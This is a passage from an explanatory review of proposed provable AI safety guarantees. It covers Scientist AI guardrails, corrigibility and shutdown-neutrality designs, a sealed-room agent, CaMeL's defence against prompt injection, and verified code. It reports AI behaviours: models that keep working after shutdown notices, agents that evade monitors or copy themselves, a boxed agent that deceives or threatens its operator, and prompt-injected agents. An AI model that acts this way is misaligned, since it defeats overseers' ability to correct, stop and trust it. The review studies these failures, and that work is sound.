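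People also have to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't think theirs has to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. Designers can write it in ordinary language instead of as a formula, and the posterior can spread its probability over several readings. If one plausible reading makes an answer harmful, the estimated risk goes up and the guardrail is more likely to withhold the answer. Designers therefore don't have to formalise harm, which Bengio considers practically impossible where people and society are involved. However, this approach works only if the posterior includes the right reading.

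Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but they don't provide an algorithm for it. Some records are hard to classify. A published measurement, for example, may be a fact about the world or only a claim by the laboratory. Their rule is to treat doubtful records as claims, which is cautious, but a false claim wrongly labeled as a fact could mislead the Predictor about many other things.

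The guarantee also holds only if developers train the Predictor from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it would not cover an existing language model retrained with the new method, although he hopes to show experimentally that such retraining reduces deception. He expects that the guarantee will not cover the first prototypes either.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI may have information that it doesn't report. Suppose a model has detected that a pressure sensor is stuck, but has learned to answer as a human operator would, and the operator trusts the sensor. The model will report that the pressure is fine. Developers can't easily train this away, because they would need examples in which they know the truth and the operator doesn't. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

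Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by treating "the sensor is stuck" and "an operator said the sensor is fine" as different statements from the start. When it reasons at length, its Explainer component proposes statements in ordinary language that might explain the data, and its Predictor gives each a probability. People can read these statements, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

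A network might still have beliefs that it can't express in words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their design doesn't fully solve ELK. The meaning of its statements may also drift. "The sensor is stuck" might come to mean "an expert would say that the sensor is stuck", which would bring back the original problem. When asked after his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift. He and his colleagues answer that the same sentence has to fit many kinds of evidence, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims, so a wrong meaning should make the data harder to explain. This is plausible where measurements are common, but less convincing for questions about what people want, where the data are almost entirely claims.

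Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution, only that the AI never confidently calls a dangerous action safe. If the AI answers "I don't know" to a question it could answer, the guardrail can treat that as a reason for caution. In the paper, however, this property holds only in the limit and for nearly all queries, and it depends on the assumption that the Predictor converges to P on the questions people actually ask. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on rare questions.

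### The paper and its publicity

LawZero announced the paper on 2 July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), saying that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small". The paper proves only that the chance is at most C_bad × R_shell, and argues that this bound should be small. According to its conclusion, nobody has yet formally established that R_shell is small for any specific scenario.

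Near the end of the announcement, LawZero states that the argument covers one risk, rests on assumptions, and excludes misuse, one-off honest mistakes and agents built on the Predictor. LawZero doesn't mention that the posterior may fail to recognise a hazard, that attackers may choose the queries, or that people have to define the harm.

The paper excludes attackers who choose the queries, but LawZero proposes a use in which they could arise. Its research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring frontier AI systems, and an AI trying to get past a monitor is such an attacker. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in a completely adversarial contest there is always a way around an imperfect guardrail. His remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's errors, but that isn't possible when the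 agent is another company's finished model.

In the same interview, before the paper came out, Bengio claimed an "exponentially small probability" of serious harm for both the Predictor and an agent based on it. The paper covers only the Predictor and leaves agents to future work. Bengio did acknowledge that the guarantee is not 100% and doesn't stop people from misusing the AI.

In the introduction on LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues write that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the 14 July version of the paper, they changed this to the more modest claim that it "is given no stake". Designers can control what they give the Predictor, but it could still develop a dangerous tendency, and the theorem only limits the probability of that.

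The word "honest" can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues mean that the Predictor reports its probabilities without trying to influence anyone, so an honest answer may be wrong. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that only something we could trust as a person can be honest. A safety case that depends on preventing agency therefore can't also depend on honesty, and they suggest "reliability" instead. Ward also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper. Changing the word wouldn't change the theorem, but it would make readers ask how reliable the Predictor is, and on which questions.

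### The earlier harm bound

An earlier theorem does concern the true probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A system that rejects every action that is too risky under any of these theories will never accept one that is too risky under the correct theory. Such a system would be overly cautious, so the paper lets it ignore theories that the data have made sufficiently implausible.

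Their rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every time:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory still on the list.

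This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never drops below δ times its prior, so it stays on the list. The theorem doesn't require the data to be independent. With enough independent data, a simpler rule works in which only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm is used.

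Suppose three theories predict how likely a valve repair is to cause an explosion:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 29% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 10 |

The weighted average is about 0.14%, so a guardrail that uses the average and allows up to 1% would permit the repair. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and we want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.5%. Theory C then stays on the list, the bound is 10%, and the guardrail blocks the repair. If new data reduce C's probability to 0.4%, it drops off the list and the bound falls to 0.1%.

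Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true theory's prior probability. To be safe, designers have to choose a very small α, which keeps many alarming theories on the list. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. The agent began with equal belief in 1,024 possible reward rules, one of which was true, so the true rule's prior was about 0.001, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is larger than that.

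LawZero's announcement of the later paper says there is "no trade-off" between accuracy and safety. That may be true, since a better Predictor can rule out false alarms. But a guardrail that blocks more actions is less useful, and this experiment shows how much usefulness can be lost.

### Can anyone check realizability?

The harm bound assumes realizability, meaning that the theories the system considers include the true one, with a prior probability above zero. In the valve example, if every theory assumed that the pressure sensor works but the sensor was stuck, they might all predict that a dangerous repair is safe. The bound would then be false, however much data the system had.

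The 2026 safety theorem avoids this assumption only because it measures danger by the posterior. The argument that the Predictor is accurate still relies on the assumption, which Bengio and colleagues defend by arguing that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 commentary on the harm bound, objects that checking realizability, the assumption that the system's theories include a correct one, is as hard as the original problem. We would have to know that the system models the world well enough to predict harm, and anyone who could establish that for an AI in open-ended use would already have solved much of the safety problem. The commentary calls the theorem a precise first step and doesn't present the objection as a refutation.

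The best reply is that including the truth is much easier than identifying it. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a three-digit lock can still be certain of including it in a list by writing down all 1,000 possibilities. Similarly, the set of all computer programs contains every theory that a computer can run, and designers can know this without examining the theories. They do have to assume that some program describes the world correctly, but this is a much weaker claim than that a particular model does.

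This reply avoids the circularity, but it gives each theory a tiny prior probability. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and each extra bit halves its prior, the prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹. For the guarantee to hold, α must be even smaller, so an enormous number of alarming theories may stay on the list and block useful actions. No computer could go through them all.

The commentary also claims that the bound has no approximate version for cases where the true theory isn't among those considered. A theory can predict everyday events almost perfectly and still fail to predict a rare explosion, so the bound can fail even when the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, as Bengio and colleagues note it does with independent data.

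An easier option is to add a theory that overestimates the danger, like the cautious valve models in the previous section, and never remove it from the list. The bound then holds even if every other theory is wrong. But for an AI that advises millions of people on any subject, a theory pessimistic enough to be safe would probably block most of its answers.

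## Which single safety properties have other designs been proved to have?

Researchers have designed agents that provably wait for permission, agents that won't accept a loss to delay their own shutdown, and agents that have no reason to seek power outside a sealed room. Another design stops an AI agent from following new instructions in the text it reads. The results about shutdown and power rest on assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for a capable AI system, and each design leaves most other harms possible.

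### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people ask it to, doesn't interfere with the request, and otherwise does its job well. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers. Corrigibility is hard to combine with ordinary goals, because an agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Suppose an agent earns a point for each report it writes and could write ten more today. If someone is about to switch it off, and blocking the switch takes as long as writing one report, the agent earns nine more points by blocking it and none by allowing it.

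The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised this in a 2024 theorem. Under conditions such as consistent preferences, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the future in which it keeps running, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers the future in which it is shut down. One of the conditions is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the switch in itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent which cares about people's wishes would mind tampering, and would also treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. This is a good reason to doubt that every capable agent will resist shutdown, but it isn't a guarantee, because developers would still have to show that their agent cares about people's wishes.

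The evidence from real models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept working after a shutdown notice in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

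An older proposal, Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference", gives an agent the same utility for shutting down as it would otherwise have expected. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a naive version can still give the agent a reason to avoid reaching the switch.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the agent's goal into five components and gives the safety components much larger weights than the task. The weights in this example satisfy the theorem's conditions:

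| Component | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for permission, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 8 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent leaves other options open, −1 if it doesn't | 3 |
| Task | Between −1 and +1 | 1 |

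Suppose the agent wants to restart a pump and knows the operator will refuse. Restarting the pump scores +1 on the task component and a refusal scores −1, so an agent with only that component would disable the switch and restart the pump. With all five components, acting without permission scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. Waiting and telling the truth scores at least 8 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 8. Lying to get permission scores at most 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, so the agent waits and tells the truth.

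Nayebi proves that this works for any weights with large enough gaps between them. If a policy sometimes acts without permission, replacing each such action with waiting raises its average score, so the original policy wasn't the best one. The same argument rules out lying and unnecessary side effects. The best policy therefore always waits for permission, tells the truth and keeps its impact low, and pursues the task only within those limits.

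The theorem is about a one-round game in which the agent can act, wait or switch itself off. If it waits, the rules ensure that the operator's "off" works. A real agent might have other options, such as copying itself to another computer first. The paper also counts any state that follows an order to shut down as "shut down", so the switch-access component always scores zero and has no effect, though the proof doesn't need it.

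An agent that asks permission for every action is only as safe as the person who answers. In Nayebi's example, a perfectly corrigible agent makes people worse off because its operator approves everything.

A real agent would have to learn the five scores, and it wouldn't always find the best policy. For one round, Nayebi proves that

probability of a violation ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × learning error).

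The three Δs are the smallest amounts by which waiting beats acting, truth beats lying, and low impact beats high impact. In the example they are 3, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most about 8%. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation, and a network that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in rare situations.

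### When the game has many rounds

With more than one round, an agent might break a rule now to gain more later. The proof handles this with a discount factor γ, which makes a reward count γ times as much for each round of delay. Every Δ must exceed the most that all the later rounds could be worth, which is

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ),

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights from top to bottom and B is the highest possible task score.

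Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for values of γ up to 1/3 at most, but the true limit is lower. Δ₃ can't be larger than α₄. The conditions also make α₂ and α₃ larger than α₄, and α₁ larger than 1.5 × α₄, so the weights in the brackets add up to more than 4.5 × α₄. The requirement then becomes 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 0.1. An agent with so low a γ barely considers anything beyond the current round, whereas developers commonly use values between 0.9 and 0.99. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is higher. But clipping every round's reward to the same range also limits the Δs, so it can't help once γ reaches 0.5.

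A low discount factor also weakens the bound, because the agent can make large mistakes in later rounds that barely lower its total score. The bound multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. For ten rounds at γ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1,111,111,111. The bound is then vacuous unless the errors are more than a billion times smaller than the Δs. Nayebi also derives a lower limit on how much people benefit over many rounds, but that limit is never above zero.

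The one-round theorem therefore supports the useful design principle of keeping obedience separate from the task and giving it more weight. The many-round theorem doesn't yet give a meaningful guarantee for an agent that plans ahead.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

An attacker could overwrite the agent's values. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is much like that of Rice's theorem.

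Nayebi then limits the check to a fixed number of steps and states that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the agent has zero probability of a violation in that time. The check needn't reveal the agent's weights or its users' data. As stated, the claim about zero probability can't be right unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms. An agent could guess a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is correct. Deciding whether it has any chance of misbehaving would then require deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Random trials can still show that violations within the chosen period are rare.

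Nayebi says the remaining work is the ordinary machine-learning problem of measuring the five scores accurately. Nayebi suggests signals developers could use, but notes that those for honesty and side effects work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens and would need richer data for agents that run for hours. Designers would also have to set the weights by hand.

### An agent with no stake in how long it runs

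In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) looks for a safeguard that works even if the agent has the wrong goals. He proposes that developers train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

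Lacking a preference between long and short trajectories is different from valuing them equally. If an agent rates a short and a long trajectory at exactly 5 points each, one extra point for the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley's agent would still choose between them at random, however much better either became. His 2024 theorem doesn't apply to his agent, because it assumes that when an agent has no preference between two options, a small improvement to one always makes the agent prefer it.

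The argument that the agent won't resist shutdown has four steps:

1. A competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length. Allowing and resisting shutdown are therefore gambles over the same lengths, with different probabilities.
2. The agent has no preference between outcomes of different lengths.
3. A competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Someone with no preference between ice-cream flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.
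4. So the agent won't pay to change when it shuts down. If every way of resisting has a cost, it never resists.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

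An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

The condition in the last step is that for every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one of them. This is plausible when resisting only uses up time or resources. But if taking over a second server would make the agent harder to switch off and also double its output, resisting would be better at every length, and a neutral agent would do it. In an online discussion of the training experiments, a defender of the proposal also accepted that it gives no guarantee about agents the original agent creates, but argued that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them, so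 people would probably notice.

### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method for this. The agent does the same task many times and gets less reward whenever it repeats a trajectory length. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it gets the most reward by choosing the length at random.

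In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their results, so they reran the experiments with larger models and published the new results in October 2026.

One test asks the model to summarise a legal case. There is a 65% chance that shutdown will come early, in which case the summary will score 3 out of 10, and a 35% chance that it will come late, in which case it will score 9. The model can spend time on a script that makes late shutdown 75% likely, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its average would write it and a neutral one would not. A second test uses similar choices in which the average gain is small. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often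 each model paid to delay shutdown:

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, neutrality training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training has a clear effect, which carries over to a kind of choice the models never saw in training. But the theorem doesn't apply to these models, because a truly neutral agent would never pay and they still pay in 45% to 93% of cases. When delaying shutdown improves the score at one or both lengths without lowering it at either, the models delay it at least 95% of the time, as the theory predicts. The models were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, not using tools that could prevent a real one.

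### Does neutrality make agents less useful?

Cullen and colleagues report that their language models stayed almost perfectly useful after training. However, they measure usefulness relative to the trajectory length the agent chooses. Suppose an agent in a simple game can collect 1 coin before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and then collect 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because it collects every available coin at each length.

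Thorstad argues that this loss can be arbitrarily large, since the longer game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always went for the longer game would have the kind of preference that could lead it to resist shutdown.

Outside such games, Thornley expects agents to face gambles over how long they run, so they wouldn't choose at random between a short and a long run. He argues that neutral agents can be useful in these situations, but nobody has yet tested this. Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, because a neutral agent will refuse to write the script in the legal test even if its user would accept the lower scores in exchange for a better average.

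### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent with no incentive to gain power over the outside world. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the session, and the agent acts only to maximise its reward within that session. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards are final, so gaining power outside would not increase them.

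However, the agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it could wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which someone outside might later alter. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this conclusion fits the evidence as well as the correct one. An agent that believed this theory might try to persuade the operator to arrange the tampering after leaving the room.

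Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving a theory a lower starting probability the more memory it needs to predict what happens during a session. A theory in which outside events affect the rewards has to model the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory. Each extra memory cell multiplies the starting probability by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2 and the theory needs 100 extra cells, its starting probability is about 10³⁰ times lower.

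They call a theory benign if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same session have caused. Their theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles on benign theories for good approaches 1. This requires several assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
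- The true description of the world is among the agent's theories (realizability).
- Any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.

The memory assumption is the most unusual. Cohen and colleagues found that programs that had done well on a public set of game-like tasks used more memory in larger environments. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

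They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. The result is therefore stronger than a safety guarantee for a machine that does nothing. But the agent must consider theories of the whole world, and its designers call it "not remotely tractable".

The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and Cohen and colleagues give only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then. They argue that the agent will quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody knows how small β has to be. Making it smaller also lowers the starting probability of the true theory, so the agent may need more experience before it predicts well.

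An agent with no interest in the outside world has no reason to protect it. The agent earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as dangerous, because people can discover the error and try again. That is reasonable for a faulty mathematical proof, but less so for a medicine or valve design that people use before anyone finds the mistake. Cohen and colleagues worry more that the agent might threaten the operator with some outside harm, but they think the threat would be weak because the operator could leave the room and do nothing.

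### Keeping instructions apart from data

Many of today's AI agents need access to email and the web, so they can't work in a sealed room. They face a more immediate danger called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, protects against this by separating the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads.

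Suppose a user asks an agent to send last week's minutes to Anna. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the minutes, looks up Anna's address and sends the email. Another model reads documents to extract details such as the address, but it can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. It checks each action against rules before carrying it out, such as "send minutes only to people who already have access to them".

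The program exists before the agent reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add a step to it. The text might still change the address, but the software will block the email if the rules forbid sending the minutes there. These protections don't depend on the language models resisting the attack. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, the design treats the model as a black box, so it also works for models whose internals nobody can inspect.

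The argument depends on the software tracking data correctly. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of Python's features make the programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. For instance, an error that stops a program can reveal something about the data that caused it. The paper proposes using a stricter language.

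The protection makes some tasks impossible. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent can't write the program before reading the email. Strict rules can also block legitimate actions or interrupt the user with requests for approval.

CaMeL guarantees that orders hidden in data can't change the program the system runs. A document with false figures can still lead to a false summary. The design also doesn't stop a user from asking for something harmful, and it relies on the model that writes the program, which may misunderstand the request or pursue a goal of its own.

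### The four designs compared

| Design | Property | Main assumption | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi's ranked goals | The agent waits for permission and tells the truth | It has learned all five scores accurately in every situation | Careless approval, agents that plan ahead, options outside the game |
| Thornley's neutral agents | The agent never pays to change when it shuts down | Training makes it fully neutral, and resisting always has a cost | Resistance that also helps with the task, new agents it creates, loss of usefulness |
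| Cohen and colleagues' sealed room | The agent eventually has no incentive to affect the outside world | The room leaks nothing, and theories that involve the outside world need more memory | Behaviour before the limit, convincing but wrong answers, a version that computers can run |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add actions or send data where the rules forbid | The software tracks data correctly, and the rules are right | False information, harmful requests, errors or hidden goals in the model that plans |

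## What can be guaranteed by checking outputs and code instead of the model?

An AI's answer or program can come with a guarantee if people can specify precisely what makes it correct and the AI can prove that it meets the specification. A small checker then accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to verify the AI. In 2026 an AI model used this method to prove that test programs for 123 software libraries never crash, within stated limits. The method doesn't work for advice or strategy, because people have no agreed specification of what makes either one good.

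Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proof checking, because the checker may reject correct answers that come without a proof. The computation needed to check a proof also doesn't grow with the size of the model that found it.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this idea, which they called proof-carrying code, for operating systems that run programs from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and each program must come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.

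In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) worked through the example of a short machine-code routine that sums a list of numbers. The safety policy lets the routine read only memory addresses that hold valid data and requires the result to be an integer.

1. The routine's author states an invariant for its loop, as in the valve proof. At the start of each pass, one register holds the rest of the list and another holds an integer.
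2. From the code, the invariant and the policy, a simple program computes a logical formula. If the formula is true, the routine obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
4. The recipient computes the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.

The recipient can then run the routine any number of times without further checks. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the altered code still obeys the policy. A digital signature gives less assurance, because it shows only who supplied the code, and even trusted authors make mistakes.

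Necula's policy doesn't require the routine to return the correct sum, so a routine that always returns 0 would pass.

### Soundness for every single answer

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the idea to the answers of a neural network. In their example, Bob asks a language model an algebra question and it answers 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but this doesn't tell Bob whether 42 is right. A "self-proving" model would also have to convince a verifier, which is ordinary software that asks the model follow-up questions, partly at random. The verifier has a soundness error s if

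for every question, every wrong answer and every possible model, the probability that the verifier accepts the answer is at most s.

The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the model has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works. Rewarding a model for convincing the verifier therefore can't teach it to get wrong answers accepted more often than that. Rewarding a model for convincing people carries no such guarantee.

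The model's own performance is guaranteed only on average. Suppose it convinces the verifier on 95% of typical questions, and s is one in a million. Then at least 94.9999% of its answers to such questions are correct. On unusual questions it may fail every time, but the verifier will still reject nearly all its wrong answers. An attacker who tries a million times might have up to a 63% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. Running the whole check twice with fresh random numbers reduces s to one in a trillion.

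Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each answer. These proofs can be very short. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it is enough to show that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The equation means that any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

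### A sorting routine and its specification

Suppose an AI writes a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification. If we also require the output to be as long as the input, a list of zeros still passes. The missing condition is that the output must contain each number exactly as often as the input does. For the input 2, 1, 2, the three specifications give these verdicts:

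| Output | Ascending order | Ascending order and same length | Ascending order and same numbers, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 0, 0, 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 1, 1, 2 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 1, 2, 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

One way to use the full specification is to have a checker test every output by comparing neighbouring numbers and counting how often each number occurs. If the routine has a bug, the checker will reject the wrong output, but the user still won't have a sorted list.

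The other way is for the AI to prove once that the routine sorts every list. Suppose the routine takes each number in turn and moves it left past any larger ones. The proof can use the invariant "the first k numbers are in order, and the list contains the same numbers as at the start". This is true for k = 1, since a single number is in order. Each step extends it to one more number, because swapping neighbours doesn't change which numbers are in the list, and the new number stops when it is in place. After the last step, the whole list is in order. The proof must also show that the routine finishes, which follows because each number can move left only a limited number of times. The checker verifies these inferences without sorting any lists.

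The full specification allows only one output for each list, so even a malicious AI can't influence the result. But a routine could sort correctly and also send a copy of the list to a stranger. To prevent this, the specification needs a policy on permitted operations, like Necula's. Unlike sorting, most tasks have many outputs that meet the specification, and the AI can choose among them.

### How often AI succeeds

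Max Tegmark uses the word "vericoding" to describe a person writing the specification and an AI writing both the program and the proof. In a November 2025 talk, he reported that AI succeeded on 82% of such tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people supplied the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The differences between languages may partly reflect how much of the proof their tools find automatically. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that the language's tools automate much of the work, though users often have to add hints such as loop invariants.

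A failed attempt at a proof only wastes time. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Tegmark says a checker needs only 300 lines of Python, which people can inspect far more easily than a neural network.

Tegmark would like developers to use their most powerful networks to write verified software, then deploy that software instead of the networks. He says that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask him to write the program rather than steer the rocket himself. Tegmark also conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into programs. He supports this by comparing cats, which can't write code, with people, who can turn a modest part of what they know into code, but this is only an analogy. The plan also requires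 someone to specify what each program should do, which is easier for a program that flies a rocket than for one that teaches.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

The seL4 kernel shows how much expert work a proof took before language models could write one. It has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED* that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

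In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

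Lim and colleagues describe how Anthropic and Theorem reused 239 existing test programs instead of writing specifications by hand. The libraries already had these small programs for fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem's software compiled each program together with its library and generated the claim that the compiled program always finishes normally. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker Rocq checked it.

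When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the claim for the new version. Claude could have made the proof easy by patching the library to do almost nothing, so Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the changes. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing is unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

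The comparison with seL4's twenty person-years shows how much cheaper proofs have become, but the two projects proved different things. seL4's proof covers everything its specification says the kernel should do. The library proofs mostly show that particular test programs don't crash:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The function calls in 239 test programs | Other ways of using the same libraries |
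| Crashes, memory errors and failed checks | Wrong results that the test doesn't check for |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread, which do one thing at a time | Errors that arise when several threads interact |
| A formal model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors | Hardware faults, and processors of other kinds |

The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the real Python, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET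 says the roughly 850 programs where they differed were known special cases.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends the method to x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V. It presents a proof about an entire Linux program. Both projects verify the compiled program instead of its source code, so a bug in the compiler can't undermine the proof.

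### A correct proof that misses a bug

Lim and colleagues show how a library can have a correct proof that it won't crash and still contain a serious bug. In their example, a program opens a block of data, reads from it in one or more chunks, and closes it. The library should limit each read to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the block's total size as the limit.

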